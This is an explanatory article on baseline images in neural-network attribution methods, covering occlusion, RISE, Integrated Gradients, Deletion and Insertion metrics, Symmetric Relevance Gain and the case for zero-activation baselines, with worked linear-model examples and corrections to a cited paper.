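# Images that carry no content for a neural network, and their use as baselines

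## Baselines and the explanation methods that use them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "fire engine". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights fitted to labelled photographs during training. Reading these weights does not explain why a particular picture got its label. Explanation methods try to answer that question, and many of them do so by removing part of the picture and measuring how the scores change.

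The network needs a value for every pixel, however, so any part removed from an image has to be replaced with something. Researchers call the replacement values a *baseline*. The usual choices are black, grey, blur or random noise, which look empty to a person but may not be empty for the network. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proposed computing the baseline from the network under study instead, by searching for an image that activates its last internal layer as little as possible. The reasons for wanting such an image come from how older methods use baselines.

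### From pixels to class scores

It helps to split a classifier in two. The larger part by far, the feature extractor, passes the pixels through a long series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that a layer puts out are its activations, and the layer at the end of the feature extractor is the *penultimate layer*. What follows it is the *head*, a single linear map that multiplies the penultimate activations $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias vector $b$:

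$$z = Wh + b$$

The entries of $z$ are the *logits*, one raw score per class. A softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The head receives only $h$, so a detail of the image that does not change the penultimate activations cannot affect the output.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran a test photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball through a network trained on ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes). The feature extractor turns the photograph into activations, the head turns those into 1,000 logits, and the logit for "Pomeranian" is the highest. An *attribution map* for that answer gives each pixel or region of the photograph a number for how much it mattered to the Pomeranian score. Ideally, the high numbers are on the dog.

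### Where the baseline enters

Zeiler and Fergus made their map by occlusion, sliding a grey square across the photograph and recording the network's output at each position. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top class became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) defines the map's value at each position as the original score minus the score with the patch in place. It reports tests of patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide, with 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. The baseline is the grey of the square. Other researchers soon replaced the grey with random pixel values, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

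RISE, a method that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, hides many scattered regions at once. It draws a coarse grid of zeros and ones, 7 by 7 in their experiments, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by the result. The network scores the dimmed image, and the whole procedure repeats 4,000 or 8,000 times depending on the network. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ in image $I$ is then the average score $f$ over the masks $M$ that kept it:

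$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

The baseline in this formula is easy to overlook because it is implicit in the multiplication $\odot$. A mask value of zero sets the pixel to zero, so the baseline is an image of zeros.

The colour that zero represents depends on the preprocessing. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average of the training images from every photograph before it reached the network. After a step like this, zero means the average colour, which is grey for most collections of natural photographs, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. Without this subtraction, zero means black. Two papers that both report a "zero baseline" may therefore have used different colours.

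Integrated Gradients uses the baseline as a starting point and not as a filler. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, were looking for a repair to the simplest kind of attribution, which takes the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and a network that is already sure of its answer may hardly respond to tiny changes even in the pixels it depends on. Their remedy was to begin at a baseline image $x'$, move in a straight line to the actual image $x$, and add up the gradients along the way. For pixel $i$ and score $F$:

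$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A toy function from their paper shows the difference. Let $F(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At the input $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method assigns $x$ an attribution of 0. With the baseline $x' = 0$, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½, and multiplying by $(2 - 0)$ gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the function. The attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

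Completeness also shows that Integrated Gradients explains the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, so changing the baseline changes the quantity being explained. Even so, papers often give the choice of baseline only a single line in the methods section. For example, in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) ran their path methods with 200 steps from a black image and described this as standard practice.

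### Deletion and Insertion

Baselines turn up again when researchers grade the maps. Comparing a map with a box that a person has drawn around the object tests agreement with people, and a network may well have recognised a car partly by the road under it. A map that highlights the road would then be right and would lose marks for it. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a score for *faithfulness*, meaning how well the map reflects what the network actually uses, and proposed two. Deletion works as follows:

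1. Rank the pixels of the image from most to least important according to the map.
2. Record the network's probability for the class in question on the intact image.
3. Replace the highest-ranked pixels that remain with the baseline, and record the probability again.
4. Repeat until the baseline has replaced the whole image.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

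Insertion instead starts from an image that is all baseline, restores the original pixels from the highest-ranked down, and again takes the area under the curve. At the common image size of 224 by 224 pixels, the official code removes or restores 1% of the pixels (502) per step, as do the experiments in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026).

A low Deletion score is good because removing the cause of a decision should undo it. Suppose, to use an example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), that a network gives "goldfinch" a probability of 95%, which falls to 60% once the top tenth of the pixels is removed. If a map ranked the pixels less accurately, the probability would stay near 95% for longer and the area under the curve would be larger. For Insertion, a large area is better, since a few well-chosen pixels should be enough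 to bring the class back. On ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet network, Petsiuk and colleagues measured 0.108 for Deletion and 0.727 for Insertion with RISE maps. The scores were 0.123 and 0.677 with maps from Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a convolutional layer by their gradients.

Picard and colleagues write both scores as sums. Let $u$ be the list of the $d$ pixels in order of importance, $u_{1:i}$ its first $i$ entries, $\neg u_{1:i}$ all the others, and $\Pi(x, s)$ the image $x$ with the pixels in $s$ set to the baseline:

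$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x, u_{1:i})\big), \qquad \mathrm{Insertion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x, \neg u_{1:i})\big)$$

Their $f$ is the logit of the class, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues tracked its probability. The two can change differently, because the probability also falls when another class's logit rises.

This reasoning assumes that $\Pi$ only removes information. If the filler is itself evidence for or against some class, the curve mixes the effect of removing the original pixels with the effect of adding new ones. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of photograph on a plain canvas for a balloon with a print on it, so for Insertion they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image, which exposes no sharp edges. For Deletion they kept a constant colour, because a good classifier can often make up for a small blurred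 patch from its surroundings. There is still no standard choice of baseline. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred references. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, which of the two best methods ranked higher under Deletion depended on the filler.

### The common baselines

Picard and colleagues tested eleven baselines, which fall into four families.

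| Family | Baselines | What survives of the original pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colours | zero; the mean colour of the dataset; its median colour; one colour drawn at random | nothing |
| Noise | values drawn evenly between 0 and 1; values drawn from a normal distribution | nothing if the noise replaces the pixel, a disturbed copy if it comes on top |
| Local averages and shuffles | the average colour of the image itself; its pixels shuffled across the whole image, or only within a neighbourhood | the colours, averaged or out of place |
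| Scrambled spectra | Fourier magnitudes in random order; Fourier phases in random order | the phases or the magnitudes, whichever the scrambling leaves alone |

The last row refers to shuffling the phases of an image's Fourier transform. The transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. Shuffling the phases keeps the strength of every wave but moves the crests, so the waves no longer add up to a dog.

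Blur, though not among the eleven, belongs with the local averages because it replaces each pixel with a weighted mean of its neighbourhood. Sturmfels and colleagues note that using it as a baseline biases Integrated Gradients. A pixel that resembles its neighbours differs little from its blurred version and so tends to get little credit, which makes the map favour edges and fine texture.

### The case for black, and its blind spot

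Sundararajan and colleagues gave reasons for using a black baseline. People assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause, and an attribution method needs an image to represent that absence. They recommended checking that the baseline scores near zero for the class, because completeness then lets one read the attributions as shares of the image's own score. They did not think this was enough, since a photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial perturbation can score zero for "elephant" and still clearly show the microscope. The baseline should also convey "a complete absence of signal", which a black image does for human viewers while remaining a valid input to the network. They added that random noise has the same property, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

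Passing the near-zero test does not show that an image is empty for the network. Softmax probabilities add up to one, so if a black image scores almost zero for "goldfinch", the other 999 classes must share nearly all the probability, and one of them could receive most of it. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, describe a related problem in DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them. It still produces boxes and class scores when given an entirely black image. They still defend the black image as a baseline because zero is the implicit reference for pixel values, and they use the network's output on black as the reference for its outputs. This consistently measures inputs and outputs against the same image, but it does not make that image empty for the network.

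The formula for Integrated Gradients contains the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, which is zero wherever the image has the same colour as the baseline. Those pixels receive no attribution, even if the network relied on them. Because the attributions must still sum to the full difference in score, the other pixels receive all of it. Sturmfels and colleagues show a killer whale whose black parts stay dark in the map for this reason when the baseline is black. They also give the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of zero. The level would be fatal, and a model may rightly flag it, but with an all-zero baseline it gets an importance of zero. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) warns that the same mistake can occur in medical images, where a standard baseline may match the intensity of the diseased tissue. Deletion with a black filler has the same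 problem. Painting black over the whale's black skin changes nothing, so a map that correctly ranks the skin first produces a flat stretch in the deletion curve and gets a worse score.

With a black baseline, the method assigns no importance to black pixels. This is reasonable if black represents a missing feature, but black pixels can also be part of an object, such as a whale. Using another constant colour creates the same problem for objects of that colour. Sturmfels and colleagues considered several alternatives. One is to set every pixel as far from its actual value as the range allows, but the resulting baseline carries a good deal of information about the original image. Random noise will match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many random baselines, or over images drawn from the training data, reduces the effect of chance matches but still requires choosing a distribution to draw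 from. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this merely postpones the problem.

People designed all these fillers by asking what a picture with something missing should look like. Picard and colleagues object that a network has its own priors, which depend on its training data, and that a patch that looks blank to a person can still carry information for the network. If so, we need to ask what counts as empty for the network.

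## Why the choice of baseline decides which explanation method wins

When a map gets a poor Deletion score on an image network, it is hard to know whether the map or the baseline is at fault, because nobody knows exactly which pixels the network uses. Picard and colleagues therefore also studied a linear model, where the weights show the effect of every pixel. Even there, changing the baseline can change which explanation method scores best. One of the two results they give for this has the order backwards, but correcting it does not change the conclusion.

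### A zero baseline on a linear model

The model multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and adds a constant $b$:

$$f(x) = x \cdot w + b = \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i w_i + b$$

Suppose that replacing pixel $i$ with the filler lowers the output by $\delta_i$. In a linear model, this drop is the same whether or not other pixels have been replaced. With a zero baseline, $\delta_i = x_i w_i$, because replacing the pixel removes its whole contribution.

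Deletion adds up the outputs after each removal. The drop from the first pixel removed lowers all $d$ of these outputs, the drop from the next pixel lowers $d-1$ of them, and so on down to the last pixel, which lowers only one. If $u_k$ is the $k$-th pixel to go, then

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d}(d-k+1)\,\delta_{u_k}$$

A lower score is better, so the largest drops should get the largest multipliers. By the rearrangement inequality, the best order therefore removes pixels by descending $\delta_i$, which for a zero baseline means descending $x_i w_i$.

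On a linear model, one can also write down the maps themselves. Picard and colleagues did this for six methods:

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result on the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | gradient of the output | $w_i$ |
| SmoothGrad | average gradient over noisy copies of the image | $w_i$ |
| Gradient-Input | gradient times pixel value | $x_i w_i$ |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients summed along a path from zero | $x_i w_i$ |
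| Occlusion | drop in output when the pixel becomes zero | $x_i w_i$ |
| RISE | average output over random masks that keep the pixel | $b + \tfrac{1}{2}(x \cdot w + x_i w_i)$ |

The RISE formula looks different, but $b$ and $x \cdot w$ are the same for every pixel, so RISE also ranks pixels by $x_i w_i$. The Integrated Gradients score is $x_i w_i$, not the $\tfrac{1}{2} x_i w_i$ given in the paper, because the gradient equals $w_i$ at every point of the path. Completeness also requires this, since the attributions must add up to $f(x) - f(0) = x \cdot w$. The paper's mistake doesn't change the ranking, because it halves every score.

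With a zero baseline, Gradient-Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE all produce the best possible Deletion order. Saliency and SmoothGrad ignore the pixel values, so they reach the best score only when the weights happen to give the same order.

A linear model with two input pixels has weights $w = (3, 1)$ and bias $b = 0$. For the input $(2, 1)$, the products of weight and pixel value are 6 and 1, and the output is 7. Removing the first pixel and then the second gives outputs of 1 and 0, for a Deletion score of 1. The reverse order gives 6 and 0, for a score of 6. For the input $(1, 5)$, the products are 3 and 5, so removing the second pixel first is better. Saliency assigns the map $(3, 1)$ to both inputs, so it ranks the pixels in the wrong order for the second input.

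### Added noise, and a correction

For their other result, Picard and colleagues keep the pixel and add noise to it, so that $x_i$ becomes $x_i + \xi$, with $\xi$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The noise has mean one half, so it adds $w_i/2$ to the expected output. In the notation above, $\delta_i = -w_i/2$, which doesn't depend on the pixel values, so the best order depends only on the weights.

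Their Proposition 3.2 states that Saliency and SmoothGrad, which rank pixels by descending $w_i$, minimise Deletion under this baseline. The correct order is the reverse. Noise stays in the image once it is there, so noise on a heavily weighted pixel should come as late as possible, and the order that minimises the expected score is *ascending* $w_i$. The two-pixel model confirms this:

| Input | Filler | Score if the first pixel goes first | Score if the second pixel goes first |
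|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | zero | 1 + 0 = **1** | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| (1, 5) | zero | 5 + 0 = 5 | 3 + 0 = **3** |
| (2, 1) | added noise | 8.5 + 9 = 17.5 | 7.5 + 9 = **16.5** |
| (1, 5) | added noise | 9.5 + 10 = 19.5 | 8.5 + 10 = **18.5** |

Saliency puts the first pixel first and gets the worse noise score for both inputs. Descending $w_i$ is the worst possible order here, for any number of pixels. The error is in the last step of the proof, which has to minimise a sum whose multipliers shrink from the first pixel to the last. Such a sum is smallest when the weights grow along the order, but the proof concludes that they should shrink. The proof for the zero baseline makes the same mistake but reaches the right conclusion, because its multipliers also run in the wrong direction and the two mistakes cancel.

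The correction changes which method benefits from added noise, because none of the six in the table ranks pixels by ascending weight. The best order still depends on the baseline. For the input $(2, 1)$, the best order under zero is the worst under noise, even though the model has no hidden workings. Picard and colleagues add that the best order for Deletion is also the best for Insertion, which remains true after the correction.

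Adding noise to a pixel is an unusual way to remove it, but the disagreement remains when uniform noise replaces the pixel, as it does in the experiments. On average, this replacement has the same effect on a linear model as painting the pixel a constant ½, so the drop becomes $\delta_i = w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$ and depends on the image again. Suppose 0 is black and 1 is white. With the same weights and the input $(0.6, 0.9)$, a black baseline gives drops of 1.8 and 0.9, so the first pixel should go first. A mid-grey baseline of ½ gives drops of 0.3 and 0.4, which reverses the order.

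More generally, a constant baseline $x'$ gives $\delta_i = w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which is the Integrated Gradients map for a path that starts at $x'$. On a linear model, an attribution method that uses the same baseline as the test always produces the best order, while the same method with another baseline may not. So the test partly measures whether the method and the test use the same definition of "removed".

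### What happens to rankings on image networks

In a deep network, the drop from removing a pixel depends on which other pixels have already been removed, so the formulas above no longer apply. Experiments are needed to determine whether the baseline still matters there. Before Picard and colleagues studied the instability, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* had already noted that different evaluation strategies produce conflicting rankings.

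Picard and colleagues applied over 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, running each method with the default settings of Xplique, an open-source library of explanation methods. They scored the resulting maps with Deletion on more than 2,000 validation images and repeated the scoring with each of their 11 baselines. The ranking changed so much from one baseline to another that someone promoting a particular method could pick a baseline to suit it.

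Insertion's ranking of explanation methods stayed much steadier across 14,000 explanations and the same 11 baselines. This is surprising, because in the linear case both scores depend on the baseline in the same way. Picard and colleagues do not count this steadiness in Insertion's favour, because they found that most of the score comes from images unlike the training data.

They then repeated the comparison on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with 6,000 explanations and nine baselines. Deletion was as unreliable as before. The Insertion ranking also changed somewhat with the baseline, which they suspect is due to the architecture and the data augmentation used in training. Insertion's stability on ResNet50 therefore does not seem to be a general property of the score.

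Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, had measured the same dependence a few months earlier with a different design. They divided each image into regions and removed these instead of single pixels. Their 40 test set-ups combined four numbers of regions (25, 100, 500 and 5,000), five fillers for the removed regions, and two differently trained versions of ResNet50. The fillers were the mean colour of the dataset, a colour taken from the image itself, pieces of random training images, and two kinds of inpainting. They ranked six variants of attribution methods, together with a random ordering, on 100 random ImageNet images.

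Removing the most important regions first, as Deletion does, produced 17 different rankings across the 40 set-ups, and removing the least important first produced 23. Some of the changes were at the top of the ranking. Among three common methods, Integrated Gradients ranked ahead of Saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, which passes the class score backwards through the network layer by layer) when pieces of training images filled the gaps. When a diffusion model repainted the gaps, LRP came first, Saliency second and Integrated Gradients last.

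A Deletion result depends on how many regions the test divides the image into, as well as on the filler. Blücher and colleagues measured how well each design choice predicted agreement with the most common ranking. For Deletion, the correlation was 0.57 for both the filler and the number of regions, and 0.23 for the choice of network. The filler's correlation is somewhat inflated, because the five fillers have no natural order, so they tried every order and reported the highest correlation.

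Counting distinct rankings can also overstate the problem, because two methods with almost equal scores may swap places after a small change in either score. Such a small change is less likely to explain why Integrated Gradients moves from first to last among three methods.

### Symmetric Relevance Gain

The remedy that Blücher and colleagues propose begins with the score of a random ordering. They remove regions at random and take the area under the curve, $R$, which measures how much of the image the network can still recognise as the filler spreads. $R$ is low when the filler ruins the prediction after a few regions and high when the filler blends in. They found that the random ordering consistently outperformed established attribution methods at low values of $R$, a sign that the test was flawed.

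A useful map should do better than random, so they measured the improvement in each direction. When the most important regions go first, the improvement is $R - \mathrm{Deletion}$. When the least important go first, it is $\mathrm{Insertion} - R$, because removing regions from the bottom of the ranking passes through the same images as Insertion does, in reverse. The sum of the two is the *Symmetric Relevance Gain* (SRG):

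$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - \mathrm{Deletion}) + (\mathrm{Insertion} - R) = \mathrm{Insertion} - \mathrm{Deletion}$$

The random score $R$ cancels when Deletion and Insertion are combined. This alone cannot make a ranking more stable, because $R$ is the same for every method and subtracting it does not change their order. The gain in stability must come from combining the two directions. With probabilities as outputs, all areas lie between 0 and 1, so a map can beat the random score by at most $R$ in Deletion and $1 - R$ in Insertion. These limits always add up to 1, but the filler determines how large each one is. If a crude filler gives $R = 0.1$, Deletion has very little range in which to separate good maps from bad ones, while Insertion has plenty. If a filler gives $R = 0.6$, Deletion has the larger range.

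The experiments fit this account. As $R$ increased, the spread between methods grew when the most important regions were removed first (correlation 0.88) and shrank when the least important were removed first (−0.92).

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) makes a similar correction. It measures the area between the curve and a straight line connecting the output on the original input to the output on the baseline. For a random order, this area averages zero across both directions.

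With SRG, the 40 set-ups of Blücher and colleagues produced seven rankings instead of 17 or 23, and the remaining disagreements were over the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less. For LRP, the variance across set-ups was more than twenty times smaller with SRG (0.0005) than with either of the two separate gains (0.0110 and 0.0128).

They then used SRG to compare methods, filling the gaps by simple inpainting from the surrounding pixels. Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of the other regions, scored 0.47 when they used the same filler as the test and 0.40 with the least suitable of the four fillers tried. The linear model predicts this advantage for a matching baseline. LRP scored 0.35, Saliency 0.25 and Integrated Gradients 0.23. When they repeated the comparison with four different test fillers, Shapley values with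 the matching filler scored best or within 0.002 of the best each time. Even the poorly matched version beat LRP, so although the filler can change the order of methods with close scores, it did not put a weaker family of methods first in this test.

### Does the remedy hold up?

The linear model shows why SRG cannot remove the dependence in general. Using the drops $\delta$ from before, SRG becomes

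$$\mathrm{SRG} = \sum_{k=1}^{d}(d - 2k + 2)\,\delta_{u_k}$$

The multipliers still decrease from the first pixel to the last, so the best order is again descending $\delta$, which depends on the baseline. For the input $(2, 1)$ with a zero baseline, SRG is 12 if the first pixel ranks first and 2 if the second does. With added noise, the values are −3 and −1, so the second pixel should rank first. Subtracting Deletion from Insertion helps when the two metrics rank methods differently. In the linear case, both metrics give the same ranking for any given baseline, but that ranking can change with the baseline.

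Picard and colleagues tested SRG on the ResNet50 with 10 baselines and 12 attribution methods, using the 14,000 explanations they already had. They found its ranking of the methods as unstable as those of Deletion and Insertion. This seems slightly at odds with their finding that Insertion is fairly stable on this network, but SRG is the difference between the two scores, so it can easily be unstable when Deletion is.

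Picard and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier result to the choice of fillers, arguing that Blücher and colleagues tested none that removes information thoroughly. That can be only part of the explanation, because pieces of random training images sharply reduced the network's confidence in the earlier study. Two other differences probably matter too. Twelve methods can be ranked in far more ways than six methods and a random ordering, and a longer list has more near-ties. Also, the argument that the room in both directions always adds up to 1 requires outputs between 0 and 1, so it does not apply to the logit-based scores of Picard and colleagues. Neither study separates these explanations. The safest conclusion is that SRG reduces the dependence on the filler for some sets of fillers and methods, and that the claim to have resolved the problem goes too far.

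Researchers have adopted the difference score anyway. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024) cites the inconsistency of the one-sided scores as a reason for using SRG. The study evaluates maps for three ImageNet networks on 1,000 images, removing each image in 10 equal steps and using only that image's mean pixel value as filler. Testing one filler is enough only if SRG makes the choice of filler unimportant. *Learn to Rank* also includes Insertion minus Deletion as a measure of faithfulness in its comparisons on two vision transformers.

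Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a related problem in language model tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method that gives generally high scores keeps more words, which can improve its result even if its explanations are no better. They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. The distortion comes from the amount of text that remains rather than from the filler, but in both cases a setting of the test can make one method look better than another.

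The most recent direct measurement on images is more favourable to the difference score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) reports Insertion minus Deletion for three methods on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, with three fillers. The method it introduces, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to predict maps that do well on these curves.

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
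|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The order is the same in every column, and Møller and colleagues conclude that the scores are sensitive to the filler while the ranking appears stable. But the comparison covers only three methods, and Ra-NEM was trained with all three fillers, so its first place under each is not independent evidence. Only RISE and Integrated Gradients were not trained on the test, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.128 under noise to 0.038 under blur. Scores obtained with different fillers also can't be compared. Ra-NEM scores 0.261 under blur, slightly less than the 0.267 that RISE scores under zero, so a reader who found these two figures in separate papers would rank the methods in the wrong order.

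## What it means for an image to contain nothing for a network

Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet50V2, a revised version of ResNet50, eight common baselines as whole images and recorded its top five classes for each. If an image contains nothing for the network, each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes should get an equal probability of about 0.1%. Instead, the network predicted a class with high confidence for some baselines. (They write "most" in the main text and "some" in the appendix, so "some" is the safer claim.) If the eight come from the eleven baselines they usually use, at least two are averaged or scrambled versions of a photograph, and what remains of the photograph could explain part of the confidence.

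In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. Once half of each image was black, a ResNet-50's predictions, which had been spread almost evenly over the classes, were concentrated on a few unrelated ones, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A grid of black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network was probably responding to the pattern of the squares. The problem shrank when they retrained the network on images with half the squares missing. A network's response to black squares therefore depends partly on its training.

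Noise can also act as content. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. The estimated ages went up as they added more impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

### The argument for zero activations

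Picard and colleagues' case for defining an empty image by its penultimate activations has four steps:

1. An image can affect the logits only through the penultimate activations $h$.
2. Each activation indicates how strongly the image shows some feature that the network has learned.
3. If all the activations are zero, the network has found none of its features.
4. The logits are then $z = W \cdot 0 + b = b$, so they come from the head's bias alone.

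Steps 1 and 4 are algebra and hold for any network with a linear head. Steps 2 and 3 interpret the activations, and whether the interpretation is right depends on the network.

Picard and colleagues also require that an image made only of baseline give almost equal logits for every class. They expect a zero-activation image to do so by construction, but the four steps show only that its logits equal $b$, whose entries may differ.

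### No features and no preference

Suppose a small network has two features, wheels and feathers, and three classes: car, bird and plain sky. Its head is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Wheels count for "car", feathers count for "bird", and both count against "sky".

| Activations (wheels, feathers) | Logits (car, bird, sky) | Probabilities |
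|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 79%, 11%, 11% |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 21%, 21%, 58% |
| (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 33%, 33%, 33% |

With zero activations, the network gives "sky" a probability of about 58%. The classes have equal probabilities only when $2h_1 = 2h_2 = 1 - h_1 - h_2$. The only solution is $(0.25, 0.25)$, which means the network detects a faint trace of both wheels and feathers. Detecting no features therefore gives equal probabilities only if the entries of $b$ are equal.

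In a large network, exactly equal logits may be impossible. With 1,000 classes, the penultimate activations $h$ must satisfy 999 equations. A ResNet50 has 2,048 of these activations, which is enough unknowns, but the solutions may need negative values that the network cannot produce. A standard base-size vision transformer has only 768, which in general is too few. Setting $h$ to zero always satisfies the equations, but whether any image can produce those activations depends on the architecture.

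In practice, the difference between the two conditions depends on the learned value of $b$. Kang and colleagues examined what a network would output if its representation at a late layer were zero, so that only the biases determined the output. For networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes), this output was close to the best constant output, the one that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, the best constant output is the frequency of each class in the training data.

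This test is weak when class frequencies are nearly equal, because any flat output would pass. A better test uses a second kind of network, which predicted the reward for choosing each class (+1 if right, −4 if wrong) and for abstaining (0). With ten equally common classes, the best constant answer is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and the biases nearly reproduced this uneven pattern.

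A network with zero activations thus tends to predict the base rates of its training classes. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of training photographs per class, so $b$ should be fairly flat and a zero-activation image should give nearly equal logits. If 95% of the scans in a medical training set were healthy, a zero-activation image would probably give "healthy" a probability of about 95%. This answer is defensible in the absence of evidence, since a doctor who had not looked at the scan would say the same. But the logits are not nearly equal, so anyone using such a baseline on unbalanced data has to choose between zero activations and nearly equal logits.

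The match with base rates is not guaranteed either. For a simplified class of two-class networks, Kang and colleagues prove that the final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias will reflect the class frequencies if those examples do, but otherwise it may not. Applying softmax to $b$ gives the output at zero activations, so the match is easy to check for a particular network without constructing an image.

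Some researchers directly seek a baseline that gives a neutral output, as in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) and *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025), which places the baseline on the network's decision boundary. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* instead argues that the baseline should contain no evidence for the class in question but still be a plausible image that resembles the original. A healthy version of a patient's scan would meet both conditions, even though it contains a lot of other content.

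### Zero can be a matter of convention

The argument for zero activations assumes that zero is a special value. In some networks it is not. Take any network, add a constant vector $c$ to its penultimate activations, and replace the head's bias $b$ with $b - Wc$. The logits stay the same for every image:

$$W(h + c) + (b - Wc) = Wh + b$$

The images that used to produce zero activations now produce $c$, and other images, if any, produce zero. In the example with wheels and feathers, if $c = (-0.25, -0.25)$, the new bias is $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, so zero activations now give all three classes the same probability. Both networks give the same answers, but searching for zero activations means looking for an image without wheels or feathers when using the old network, and for one with a faint trace of both when using the new network.

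Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, applied the same algebra to the network's input. They compared two classifiers of handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, with the first-layer biases adjusted to cancel the difference. Both had the same weights and made the same predictions. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero produced different maps for the two, because zero is black on the first scale and white on the second. When they defined the baseline as the darkest value in the data, the maps agreed. This second definition is based on what a pixel value represents, and a definition based on zero activations needs a similar justification.

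Sundararajan and colleagues argue that if two networks give the same output for every input, an attribution method should give them the same attributions. They call this principle implementation invariance. They reason that training can produce different weights for the same function, for instance from different random starting points, and an explanation of the function should not depend on those weights. Integrated Gradients satisfies the principle if both networks use the same baseline. If the baseline comes from each network's internal activations, two equivalent networks can have different baselines and so get different maps. A baseline defined by equal class probabilities avoids this problem because it depends only on the output.

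Sundararajan and colleagues show how this can happen with a pair of equivalent networks. One computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and the other $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(a, 0)$. Each network then applies another ReLU to the result, so their outputs are equal for every input. For the input $(0, 0)$, the value before this last ReLU is −1 in the first network and 0 in the second. A search for an internal value of zero would therefore reject this input in the first network and accept it in the second, even though both networks output 0.

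ReLU is also the best answer to the shift objection. It returns zero for every input at or below its threshold and a positive number for every input above it, so zero is the unit's "off" state. A ReLU can't add a constant to its own output, so the shift would require an extra operation in the network. In a ResNet50, each penultimate activation is the average of ReLU outputs over all positions in the image. Because these outputs are never negative, the average is zero only if the feature is off at every position.

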